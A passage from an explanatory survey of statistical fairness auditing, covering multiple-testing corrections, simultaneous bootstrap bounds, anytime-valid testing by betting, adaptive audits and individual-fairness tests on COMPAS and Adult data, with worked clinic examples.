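| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni flags only A, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags A, B, C and D. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits come from an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If all five groups were fair, a cut-off of 0.04 would produce 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 false flags on average. The auditor has four flags at that cut-off, so the estimated share is 0.2 / 4 = 5%.

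An auditor who made no correction would have flagged the same four groups. But if the four small p-values had come from an audit of 48 groups, and the other 44 were all above 0.05, the uncorrected auditor would still have flagged four groups, while Benjamini-Hochberg would have flagged only A. This is because the limits for the first four ranks would have run from 0.001 to 0.004.

If no group has a disparity, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging anything. In that case, both corrections give the same protection. They differ when some disparities are real, because Benjamini-Hochberg allows a few false flags among the true ones. Its guarantee holds on average over many audits. An auditor who flags 20 groups at a 10% false discovery rate should expect up to about two of the flags to be wrong, without knowing which.

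The list of groups also affects which groups are flagged. Suppose one group out of five has a p-value of 0.028 and the rest are above 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg does not flag it, because its limit is 0.01. The auditor then adds five overlapping slices of a group already known to fare badly, all with tiny p-values. The group with the p-value of 0.028 now ranks sixth out of ten, which raises its limit to 0.03, so the auditor flags it although its data have not changed. The auditor must therefore fix both the list of groups and the significance level before seeing the data.

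Tang and colleagues also give a single test of whether every disparity is zero. For groups that don't overlap, it amounts in large samples to comparing the sum of the groups' squared z's with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per group. With 48 groups the cut-off is about 65. This test is good at detecting small disparities spread over many groups. If every group were one standard error from the benchmark, it would reject about 98% of the time, while Bonferroni would flag at least one group only about 42% of the time. The joint test is weaker when the disparity is concentrated in one group. If a single group were four standard errors from the benchmark and the rest were fair, it would reject about 44% of the time, while Bonferroni would flag that group about 76% of the time. The joint test also doesn't identify which groups are affected, which is usually what the auditor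 needs to know.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish between **certifying** a group, which means showing that the model performs acceptably for it, and **flagging** a group, which means showing that it does not. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they control the family-wise error rate for certificates and only the false discovery rate for flags. A company that faces a penalty for a single flagged group might disagree with that ranking.

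Both tasks use the same definition of a disparity:

ε(G) = (average of L in group G) − θ.

L is the measure the auditor cares about, and θ is the target. For the clinic's false positive rate, G contains only patients who turned up, L is 1 if the model marked the patient and 0 if not, and θ is the false positive rate among all patients who turned up. By changing L and θ, the auditor can make almost any comparison between groups.

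To certify that no group fares much worse than average, the auditor needs an upper bound on ε(G) for every group, and all the bounds have to be right at the same time. Cherian and Candès get them from a bootstrap. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Calculate the observed disparity for every group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit sample, with replacement, and calculate all the disparities again.
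3. Note how far each group's new disparity falls below its original one, and keep only the largest of these shortfalls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value t that 95% of the largest shortfalls do not exceed.

The auditor then adds t to every observed disparity to get an upper bound on the true disparity. A bound fails only if the sample understates that group's disparity by more than t. All the bounds therefore hold if the largest understatement is below t, which happens 95% of the time by the bootstrap estimate.

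This simple version doesn't work when there are many small groups. The rate for a group of three people can change from 0% to 67% between resamples, so the largest shortfall nearly always comes from one of the smallest groups. The bootstrap can't estimate this variation reliably. Even if it could, every group would get the same margin t, so a group of 1,000 would get a margin meant for a group of three.

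Cherian and Candès therefore shrink the deviations of small groups before taking the maximum, by multiplying each one by roughly the square of the group's share of the sample. The upper bound becomes

observed disparity + t/share².

This makes the bootstrap reliable, but it also makes the bounds far too wide for all but the largest groups. A group with 2% of the sample gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 20%, although its standard error is only about three times as large.

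Their final version also divides each deviation by share^(3/2) times the standard deviation of L. The margin is then proportional to 1/√share, like an ordinary standard error. To keep tiny groups from dominating again, the divisor stops shrinking below a minimum share, which is 1% in their examples. Below that share, the margins widen very fast. A group with 0.25% of the sample gets a margin 16 times as wide as a group with 1%, while its standard error is only twice as large. The bounds for such a group remain valid but are rarely useful. Rescaling also somewhat widens the bounds for the very largest groups.

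One of the bootstrap's two advantages over Bonferroni is that it accounts for overlapping groups, whose errors tend to coincide. In the extreme case where two groups have the same members, the right one-sided cut-off is 1.645 standard errors, but Bonferroni would use 1.96. The clinic's 48 subgroups don't overlap, so the cut-offs would be almost the same, 3.07 for the bootstrap and 3.08 for Bonferroni.

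The other advantage is that the collection of groups can be huge, or even infinite. In one synthetic example, a model predicts ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès check 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the ranges contain the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1. Because the bounds hold for the whole collection at once, a reader can choose any interval after seeing the results and still rely on its bound. The collection must not be too complex (formally, it must have a finite VC dimension), but age ranges and combinations of ranges qualify. The guarantee also assumes independent cases and a large sample. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, the unscaled bootstrap fell somewhat short of its stated level.

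Sometimes the auditor only wants to know whether each group's disparity is below a tolerance. Cherian and Candès have a version of their method for this, which decides whether to certify each group's disparity as below the tolerance and keeps the chance of even one false certification at or below α. As in an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the disparity is not below the tolerance.

An auditor who wants to certify both the false positive rate and the false negative rate can run the method twice, at half the level each time. This loses almost no power. The two rates concern different patients, those who turned up and those who did not, so two audits at 2.5% have a combined error rate of 4.94%, close to the permitted 5%.

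### Flagging groups

For flags, Cherian and Candès test each group's disparity against the tolerance, just as for a single gap, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the resulting p-values. The standard error again comes from resampling. In a small group, a few wild resamples could inflate it, so Cherian and Candès use the median size of the deviations and divide it by 0.674. (On a bell curve, half of all results lie within 0.674 standard errors of the centre.)

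They prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α in large samples under three conditions:

- No group is a vanishingly small part of the population, and L varies within every group.
- The auditor knows the target θ in advance.
- Either the groups don't overlap, or L is a yes/no measure.

Benjamini-Hochberg can fail to control the false discovery rate when p-values depend on one another in certain ways. It works for groups that don't overlap, because their p-values are independent. Cherian and Candès show that it also works for overlapping groups when the measure is yes/no, because the p-values then have a form of positive dependence. This result covers false positive rates, since the model either flags a patient or doesn't, but not comparisons of waiting times in overlapping groups.

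Audits will often break the condition on the target, because an auditor who compares each group with the overall average has to estimate that average from the same sample. Cherian and Candès do this in their own analysis of COMPAS, so their proof doesn't strictly cover it. They expect the false discovery rate to stay under control anyway, based on other researchers' experience with the procedure and on their own simulations. An auditor who needs a guarantee for any kind of dependence can use a stricter version that Benjamini and Yekutieli published in 2001. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which for 48 groups reduces a 5% level to about 1.1%.

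### Groups found in the data

An auditor who doesn't know in advance which groups to examine can use an algorithm to search for them. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026), for example, adapts a method from psychological testing to find subgroups in which a model performs differently. It can work directly with a continuous variable such as age, so the auditor doesn't have to choose age bands first. It also separates a tendency to predict too high or too low from errors that are only more scattered.

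Such a search will find groups with high error rates even in a fair model, because it selects the groups whose error rates sampling noise raised the most. Testing those groups on the same data would count that noise as evidence of a disparity.

Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the audit sample in two. The auditor can fit a regression tree on one part. The tree repeatedly divides the patients by characteristics such as age or language so that error rates differ as much as possible between the branches, and the final branches become the groups. The auditor then tests these groups on the other part, which had no influence on the choice. The final branches don't overlap, so they also meet the condition for flagging groups.

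Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for the test. With half the patients, standard errors are about 1.4 times as large, and an auditor who would have detected a disparity 80% of the time in the full sample detects it only about half the time. The simultaneous bounds need no split, but they have wider margins, and the auditor must name the whole collection of subgroups beforehand, for example every possible age range within every language.

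### Looking at the data more than once

A clinic's model keeps running, so its auditor will want to check it repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect for clinical trials in 1969. If a researcher tests accumulating data five times at equal intervals, using the 5% level each time and stopping at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Five tests on separate samples would raise it to 23%. The increase is smaller with accumulating data because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones.

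If the auditor keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm becomes certain. As patients arrive, z drifts up and down, and it will eventually cross any fixed cut-off.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees for a monitor that updates its interval after every decision. A **pointwise** 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value at any single moment chosen in advance. With **uniform** 95% intervals, there is a 95% probability that every interval the monitor ever produces contains the true value. Uniform intervals are wider, but only they allow the auditor to raise an alarm whenever the interval excludes zero.

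The auditor could also divide the significance level, α, between the looks, using half of it for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. The total never exceeds α, but if α is 5%, the fifth look has a significance level of only 0.16%. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with uncorrected repeated testing on data about credit, income and health insurance. The uncorrected tests were occasionally the fastest to detect an unfair model, but only in settings where they raised false alarms more than half the time. The corrected tests were usually slower than the method the paper proposes.

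### Testing by betting

In that method, the auditor bets imaginary money that the model treats the two groups differently. At the clinic, the auditor waits for one Spanish-speaking and one English-speaking patient who turned up. Let S be 1 if the model had marked the Spanish-speaking patient and 0 if not, and let E be the same for the English-speaking one. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each pair:

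new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (S − E)).

The auditor must set the stake λ before seeing the pair. If λ is 0.5, for example, the auditor's wealth grows by half when the model marked only the Spanish-speaking patient, falls by half when it marked only the English-speaking patient, and stays the same when it marked both or neither.

When the model marks both groups at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely. The average multiplier is then 1, so the auditor's expected wealth stays at its starting value. In most runs the wealth shrinks, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but a few lucky runs grow enough to keep the average at its starting value.

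The auditor declares a disparity when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 at the 5% level. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of this ever happening is at most α. Suppose an auditor of a fair model could reach 20 with a probability of 6%. Stopping there would give the auditor an average wealth of at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is impossible in a game with an average of 1. The limit covers the whole audit, so the auditor can check the wealth after every patient and stop at any time.

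Wealth of this kind is an **e-process**, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the auditor stops.

A poor choice of λ slows the test but never invalidates it. Chugg and colleagues set λ using the earlier pairs. Its value starts at zero, becomes positive if the model has marked more Spanish-speaking patients and negative if it has marked more English-speaking ones, and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The auditor therefore doesn't have to name the harmful direction beforehand.

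If the true rates are 30% and 20%, as in the bigger clinic's sample, the best stake is about 0.26, and the auditor's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 225 pairs. An auditor who has to learn the stake from the data needs more pairs. The bigger clinic has only 200 Spanish-speaking patients who turned up, so even the best stake would typically leave the wealth at about 14, although the one-off z-test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.005. Part of this loss of power comes from pairing, which ignores 250 of the English-speaking patients. Chugg and colleagues' method can recover some of that part by letting the auditor bet on the average of several patients when one group arrives faster. The rest of the loss comes from allowing the auditor to stop at any time.

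They prove that the expected waiting time grows at most in proportion to 1/gap², apart from a slowly growing logarithm. Halving the gap thus takes roughly four times as many pairs, as with ordinary tests.

If the data run out before the wealth reaches 20, the auditor can, as a last step, draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and declare a disparity if the wealth is at least 20 × U. A wealth of 14 would lead to a declaration 70% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate stays within 5%, but the auditor can do this only once. A company would probably object to a verdict that depended on a random draw, so an auditor in a contested case may prefer to skip this step.

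Chugg and colleagues adapt the game to several other situations:

- **A tolerance.** The auditor plays two games, one for each direction, and subtracts the tolerance from the difference before each bet. Either game has to reach 2/α, or 40.
- **Many groups.** With 48 groups, the auditor puts them in a row and plays 47 games, one between each pair of neighbors. Any of them has to reach 47/α, or 940. Since wealth grows exponentially, this takes only about 2.3 times as long as reaching 20.
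- **Unrepresentative data.** If the clinic samples some kinds of patient more often than others, the auditor gives less weight to the overrepresented ones. The more uneven the sampling, the longer the test takes.
- **A changing model.** The clinic may retrain its model during the audit. The null hypothesis is then that the gap is zero at every moment, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

Comparing only neighbors can require many more patients. If four groups have false positive rates of 20%, 24%, 28% and 32%, the largest gap is 12 points, but neighbors differ by only 4. By the 1/gap² rule, the auditor would need about nine times as many patients to detect a 4-point gap as to detect the 12-point gap between the two extremes.

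The guarantee also requires each new pair to be a fair bet given everything the auditor has already seen. Repeat visits by a patient who gets the same score every month violate this condition, and they also invalidate the ordinary z-test.

### Audits that choose the next case

An auditor can also use earlier results to choose which case to check next. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) do this to estimate the gap in selection rates between two groups with as few queries to the model as possible. They aim for an accurate estimate rather than a limit on false alarms, but they also consider a company that swaps its model after the audit for one that gives the same answers to all the auditor's queries. Suppose the auditor queries a random 1,000 of one group's 2,000 members. If the company's type of model is flexible enough, the company can change its decisions for the other 1,000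 and shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points. The auditor can limit this shift by choosing the queries carefully.

Developers of AI systems often check them with only 10 to 50 test cases, choosing each one based on the last and stopping when they have seen enough. Standard statistical tests aren't valid under these conditions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends testing by betting to these audits.

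Zhou and colleagues look for a **failure mode**, which is any subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a given share of the total (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. This is a test of performance against a fixed standard, not of a gap between two groups. They set up two opposed null hypotheses:

- The **model's null** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system performs badly on some sizeable subgroup, though the test doesn't have to establish which one is worst.
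- The **auditor's null** is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will have homed in on a failure mode by the m-th case, and will stay on failing subgroups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor's budget is m, and a larger budget makes the audit more demanding. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before the budget is used up, because a search that has found nothing so far may still succeed. The auditor therefore bets against the model's null from the first case, but against the auditor's null only from case m onwards. The audit ends when the wealth from betting against either null reaches 1/α. No Bonferroni correction is needed because at most one of the two nulls can be true.

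Passing an audit shows that a system has no failure mode only if the auditor's search would eventually find any that exists and the budget is large enough. Otherwise, a company could pass by hiring an auditor who looks in the wrong places.

The bets compare two explanations for each result. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor suspects that the system gets only 65% right in some subgroup. A wrong answer has a 35% chance if the suspicion is correct and a 15% chance at the threshold, so it multiplies the wealth by 35/15, or about 2.3. A right answer multiplies it by 65/85, or about 0.76. If the suspicion is correct, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 25 cases. If the true accuracy is 80%, even an auditor who guesses that figure exactly will need more than 300 cases, so a very small audit can expose only severe failures.

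An auditor who starts without suspecting a particular subgroup will waste some early bets. Zhou and colleagues tried four betting schemes, and the most successful one handles this by estimating the chosen subgroup's likely accuracy from earlier results and by spreading the initial wealth over many possible starting times, so that losses during the learning period don't use it all up.

The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and a simulated system that did badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the failure was could reject the null hypothesis after 15 to 25 questions. An adaptive auditor, which used a small neural network to predict where the system would fail, usually needed more questions but did much better than auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance. None of the methods reported a failure mode when there was none, but the auditors with fixed plans often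 passed systems that had one, because their plans gave them little chance of finding it.

Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, so this failure affected a group far larger than the 5% minimum. A real failure mode in a small intersectional subgroup would be harder to find.

The second experiment used a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human readers was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor started without these figures but learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. Across their experiments, Zhou and colleagues report that an audit could sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

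An auditor could use this method to test for a disparity by setting the threshold at the system's overall accuracy minus a tolerance. This would work only if the overall accuracy were already well known, because an adaptive auditor deliberately picks unrepresentative cases, which can't be used to estimate it. The auditor also needs a pool of real cases to choose from. Zhou and colleagues warn that if a language model writes the test cases instead, the verdict applies to the population those cases represent, which may differ from the people who will use the system.

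## Theory: testing whether similar people are treated alike

Nearly all the tests so far compare group averages, and equal averages can hide very unequal treatment. Suppose the clinic's model wrongly marks 30% of the patients who turn up, in both language groups. A test comparing the two rates will find no gap. But the model marks the English speakers who booked online and the Spanish speakers who booked by phone, so among patients who book by phone, Spanish speakers always get a double-booked slot and English speakers never do. An auditor who split both groups by booking method would notice this, but real records contain dozens of such details, and nobody can split by all of them.

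Dwork, Hardt and colleagues made this objection to equal group rates in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). In one of their examples, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates. The firm can invite the right number without trying to pick the strongest, then use those candidates' poor results to justify discrimination later.

They proposed **individual fairness** instead, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to define a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is small if they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. For a yes/no decision, every pair must then satisfy

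|P(model marks x) − P(model marks y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The chances of being marked may differ by at most five percentage points for two people at a distance of 0.05, and must be identical for two people at a distance of zero.

### Moving cases to similar ones

Xue and colleagues turn this principle into a hypothesis test. They measure how much worse the model would perform if the auditor replaced cases with similar ones:

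1. Choose a distance between cases. Cases with different true outcomes count as infinitely far apart, so the auditor never turns a patient who came into one who didn't.
2. Set a small budget, ε. Moving a case costs the square of the distance, and the average cost over the whole sample may not exceed ε.
3. Find the moves within the budget that raise the model's average error the most. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.
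4. Use the rise in error as the test statistic, and compare it with a tolerance.

The auditor only needs to see the model's outputs. The method requires a finite table of possible cases, such as the four kinds of patient below. All the patients turned up, so every mark is an error. Model A is the one described above, and model B marks everyone who booked online.

| Kind of patient | Share of sample | Model A | Model B |
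|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking, booked by phone | 49% | not marked | not marked |
| English-speaking, booked online | 21% | marked | marked |
| Spanish-speaking, booked by phone | 9% | marked | not marked |
| Spanish-speaking, booked online | 21% | not marked | marked |

Suppose the auditor sets a distance of 0 between patients who differ only in language, a distance of 1 between phone and online bookers, and a budget of 0.02.

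For model A, the auditor can freely change the language of the English-speaking phone bookers and the Spanish-speaking online bookers. Together they make up 70% of the sample, and the model marks all of them after the change. The error rises from 30% to 100%, so the statistic is 0.70, even though the gap between the groups is zero.

Changing a patient's language has no effect on model B's output. The auditor can only use the budget to switch 2% of the sample from phone to online booking, so the statistic is 0.02. Yet model B marks 70% of Spanish speakers and 30% of English speakers, a gap of 40 points. A model can therefore pass either kind of test and fail the other. Model B's statistic comes entirely from the budget, so a sensible tolerance has to be higher than 0.02.

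### Why ordinary resampling can fail

The statistic comes from a sample, so the auditor needs to know how much it varies by chance. For model A, it is the share of patients whose prediction would go from right to wrong if their language changed, which the test does not count as a difference between patients. Because this share is an ordinary rate, its sampling error follows the bell curve.

The statistic does not follow a bell curve when the budget is only just large enough. Suppose changing a patient's language costs 0.1 instead of nothing, changing the booking method is impossible, and the budget is 0.07. The auditor can then move at most 70% of the sample, which is exactly the true share of patients worth moving. If that share is 72% in the sample, the budget caps the statistic at 0.70, and if it is 68%, the statistic is 0.68. About half of all samples give exactly 0.70, and the rest spread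 out below it like the left half of a bell curve. Xue and colleagues derive the general form of this distribution and show that it is a bell curve unless the budget constraint is redundant, as it is here.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws new samples of the original size, can get this distribution wrong. With 1,600 patients, the standard error of the share is 1.1 points. If the share in the sample is one standard error too low, at 68.9%, the resamples vary around that value, and only about 16% of them reach the cap, instead of half. A larger sample doesn't help, because the distance to the cap and the spread of the resamples shrink at the same rate.

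The **m-out-of-n bootstrap** draws resamples of m cases from a sample of n, with m smaller than n. Xue and colleagues suggest an m of about 2√n, which is 80 cases out of 1,600. Resamples of 80 have a standard error of 5.1 points, so a shortfall of 1.1 points is small by comparison, and about 41% of the resamples reach the cap. The auditor then multiplies the deviations by √(80/1,600) to match the real sample size. Xue and colleagues prove that a test based on this method has a false-alarm rate of at most α in large samples, provided that m grows with n but m/n approaches zero.

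The ordinary bootstrap can make both ends of the confidence interval too low, but not too high, because the statistic is the best result available within a budget and its kinks always act like a cap. As a result, an auditor trying to prove unfairness would miss more violations, and a company using the upper end to prove that its model is fair could wrongly receive a certificate.

### The trial on COMPAS data

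Xue and colleagues audited a logistic regression that they had trained to predict reoffending. They trained it on 70% of the COMPAS data and audited it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The results are evidence about models trained on these data, not about Northpointe's COMPAS instrument, although they say in their abstract that they reveal gender and racial biases in that instrument.

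The trial set the distance between two defendants to zero if they differed only in race or sex, and to infinity otherwise. The only possible moves therefore change race or sex, and they use none of the budget. The statistic is then the share of defendants whom the model classified correctly but would have misclassified if their race or sex had been different. The ordinary formula for the standard error of a rate would have been enough here, so the trial doesn't show whether the special bootstrap works in the cases that need it.

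Xue and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0365, the midpoint of several estimates of the share of American prisoners who are innocent. They reasoned that a prediction tool should add no more error than the justice system already makes. The logistic regression had an average statistic of 0.06 with a one-sided lower bound of 0.05, which is above the tolerance, so they rejected the hypothesis that it was fair. But the lower bound had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across the splits. If it was roughly normally distributed, the model would have passed in perhaps a quarter of the splits.

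The moves also show where the model treats people differently. For example, it correctly predicted that 31 black men and 19 white men over 45 would reoffend, but would have predicted the opposite if they had been white women. It treated defendants alike regardless of race and sex if they were aged 25 to 45 or had one to three earlier offenses.

Xue and colleagues then tested three methods designed to reduce gaps between groups, and a penalized regression that uses fewer variables. The last column below averages the group gaps in true and false positive rates.

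| Model | Statistic | Lower bound | Average group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 | 23 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 | 5 points |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 0.14 | 2 points |
| Learned fair representation | 0.07 | 0.06 | 9 points |
| Penalized regression | 0.02 | 0.01 | 19 points |

All three group-fairness methods scored worse than the plain model on individual fairness, although the difference for the learned representation was well within the variation between splits. Reweighting nearly closed the group gap by giving race a large weight in the prediction, so it treated defendants with the same record differently because of their race.

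The penalized regression was the only model that passed. Xue and colleagues had used a separate part of the data to choose its most accurate version that passed the test. The upper end of its interval averaged 0.02, below the tolerance, which is evidence that the violation is small rather than just a lack of evidence that it is large. The penalized model was almost as accurate as the plain model (66% against 67%), but it kept most of the plain model's group gap.

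### Searching continuous data

Incomes and waiting times can take any value, so they don't fit into a finite table. With continuous data, a computer search also isn't guaranteed to find the worst move for each case. Maity and colleagues therefore fix the search procedure in advance and test what it finds.

They measure performance by the model's **loss**, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. For each case in the audit sample, the auditor does the following:

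1. Change the features slightly, in the direction that most increases the loss minus a penalty for moving away from the original case. The penalty is λ times the squared distance.
2. Repeat this a fixed number of times. With very small steps, the path approaches a smooth curve that Maity and colleagues call a gradient flow.
3. Divide the loss at the end by the loss at the start.

If the model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.8 for the original case and 0.7 for the altered one, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.36, a ratio of 1.6. A model that treats similar cases alike should have an average ratio close to 1.

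Each case gives one ratio that doesn't depend on the other cases, so their average follows the bell curve in large samples and the test needs no special bootstrap. Suppose 400 cases have an average ratio of 1.40 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The one-sided 95% lower bound is

1.40 − 1.645 × 1.5/√400 ≈ 1.28.

Maity and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the model is fair if this bound exceeds 1.25, a tolerance they adapt from the American four-fifths rule by taking the reciprocal of 4/5. The auditor in this example would reject that hypothesis.

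The rule concerns selection rates, however, and a 25% rise in loss does not correspond to a fixed change in decisions. If the probability given to the true outcome falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the loss rises by a factor of 5.1. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the loss rises by a factor of only 1.4, although the drop in probability is larger and brings the case to the threshold for a different decision. Maity and colleagues therefore also offer a version that divides the error rate after the search by the error rate before it.

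A company could exploit the loss version. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, trained a model on COMPAS data whose scores broke a limit on gaps between similar defendants in 22% of the sampled pairs. Shrinking every score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of its original size removed all the observed violations without changing any decisions at the 0.5 cut-off. The same change would turn the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 above into 0.53 and 0.52, and the loss ratio would drop from 1.6 to 1.03. The error-rate version gives better protection because it counts decisions.

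Maity and colleagues first tried their test on simulated data with two features. Similar people could differ in the first feature but not in the second, so a fair model had to ignore the first. They applied the test to a grid of logistic regressions with different weights on the two features. The statistic rose with the weight on the first feature, whatever the weight on the second, and the test began to reject when the first weight was about 1.5. Whether smaller weights are harmless depends on the application, and an auditor who wants a stricter test can lower the tolerance towards 1. The grid shows which weights lead to rejection, but it does not measure how often the test raises false alarms over repeated samples.

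Maity and colleagues then applied the test to the Adult dataset, which contains 45,222 people and is a standard benchmark for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. None of the models used race or sex as an input. To define similarity, they trained two regressions to predict race and sex from the other features, and treated people as similar if they differed only along the directions those regressions found. The results below come from ten random splits. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions within each income class, averaged over the two classes.

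| Model | Average lower bound for the loss ratio | Splits in which the test rejected fairness | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 82% |
| Network with the race and sex directions removed | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 83% |
| Group-fairness method | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| Training for individual fairness | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 77% |

The error-rate version led to almost the same conclusions. As in the COMPAS trial, the method that reduced group gaps made individual fairness worse. When Maity and colleagues repeated the experiment on COMPAS data, the group-fairness method slightly improved individual fairness but still failed the test in all ten splits, so the two aims often conflict, but not always. The last model's success is not very surprising, because its training used the same kind of distance as the test.

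A short search reduces the test's power, because it leaves the ratios close to 1 and unfair models pass. The limit on false alarms still holds, because the null hypothesis concerns the average ratio that the same short search would find in the whole population. In the Adult experiment, the individually fair model passed at every search length, while the test rejected the unfair ones only after enough steps. Maity and colleagues advise running the search for as long as computing resources allow. They consider the method most suitable for internal investigators, because the search needs the model's gradients, which outside auditors usually can't get.

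### Who decides what counts as similar

The main objection to both tests is that their results depend on a distance someone has to choose. Model B at the clinic passed with a statistic of 0.02 because the auditor treated phone and online bookers as different. If the auditor had put them at distance zero, every phone booker could have become an online booker without adding any distance, and the statistic would have been 0.58. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to set the distance and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also called its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

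Xue and colleagues answer that their statistic is robust to small changes in the distance. They prove that switching from one distance to another changes it by at most

L × η × D² / √ε.

Here D is the largest distance between any two cases, and ηD² is the largest difference between the two versions of any moving cost. L limits how much the model's error can change per unit of distance.

This bound gives little protection in practice. A budget of ε allows an average move of at most √ε, so the statistic can't exceed L√ε even without the bound. The bound improves on that limit only if ηD² is smaller than ε. With costs between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.01, the two distances would have to agree to within 0.01 on the cost of every possible move. The proof also assumes that the model's error changes gradually between similar people, which is close to assuming that the model is individually fair.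 The COMPAS trial violates this assumption, because the model treated some defendants at distance zero from each other differently. It also violates the assumption that D is finite.

Maity and colleagues prove a similar bound for the loss ratio. It contains the factor e^(LT), where T is the length of the search and L now measures how sharply the search direction can change. In the Adult experiment T was 5, and the penalty for distance alone makes L about 100, so the factor has more than 200 digits. The theorem still shows that an auditor who learns the distance from more and more data will eventually test the right hypothesis. But the remaining error is negligible only if it shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of audited cases. Estimates usually improve only with the square root of the amount of data, so an audit of 1,000 cases could require well over a million observations to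 learn the distance.

The experiments also suggest that small changes to the distance can change the test's result. When Maity and colleagues rotated the distance in their simulation by 5 or 10 degrees, the test still flagged use of the first feature, which a fair model should ignore, but it began to reject models with large weights on the second feature, which the correct distance had allowed. In the Adult experiment, the network with the race and sex directions removed failed nine times out of ten, probably because its developers had learned those directions from the training data, while the auditor learned them from the test data. If so, two estimates of the same distance from random parts of one dataset differed enough to make a model fail.

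Later work has tried to learn the distance from human judgments. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) use questions such as whether one X-ray looks more like a second or a third. They measure fairness with Maity and colleagues' loss ratio, and find that it differs by less than 1% between the learned distance and the true one. But a computer generated the answers from a known distance, and the researchers had trained the models to be fair, so the ratio was close to 1 under both distances.

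Real people agree less well. Shah asked ten annotators per group to judge 500 pairs of defendants from each of two racial groups, with race hidden. Their agreement was about 0.55 for one group and 0.51 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Sixty other people judged how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. The middle half of the black respondents set the limit between 2 and 10 points, and the middle half of the white respondents set it between 3.5 and 18 points. The difference between black and white respondents could be due to chance, but the disagreement within each group is large.

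How much the choice of distance measure matters depends on the application. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), switching between measures made little difference to measured fairness in a hiring task but changed it noticeably in fraud detection.

Some auditors avoid having to define "similar" by changing only the protected attribute and checking whether the decision changes. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports that, for ordinarily trained models, this left 97% of decisions unchanged in a census dataset but only 26% in a law school dataset. According to *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025), tools that search for individual violations typically report that violations exist without measuring statistical significance. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (2025) does offer a test, with a fixed false-alarm rate, of whether changing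 an attribute shifts the model's outputs by more than a set tolerance.

Changing only the protected attribute would have found nothing in the Adult experiment, because the models never saw race or sex and relied on features correlated with them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) neutralizes both the protected attribute and such proxies, then checks whether a particular hiring decision changes. It calls the similarity measure "notoriously hard to obtain", and its own method needs only the ability to query the model. Someone still has to decide which features count as proxies. At the clinic, they would have to decide whether the way a patient books is a legitimate reason to expect a missed appointment or a stand-in for language.

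## Simulations: false alarms and misses when the truth is known

The limits on false alarms described so far come from proofs, and most hold exactly only in very large samples. An auditor with 300 patients can't tell from such a proof whether 300 is enough. Real data can't show this either, because nobody knows the true gap and therefore which flags are false.

A simulation can measure how often a test errs because the researcher knows whether a disparity exists. To measure false alarms, the researcher writes a model that treats all groups alike, draws thousands of random samples, runs the test on each and counts the alarms, all of which are false. To measure misses, the researcher builds in a gap of known size and counts how often the test fails to find it.

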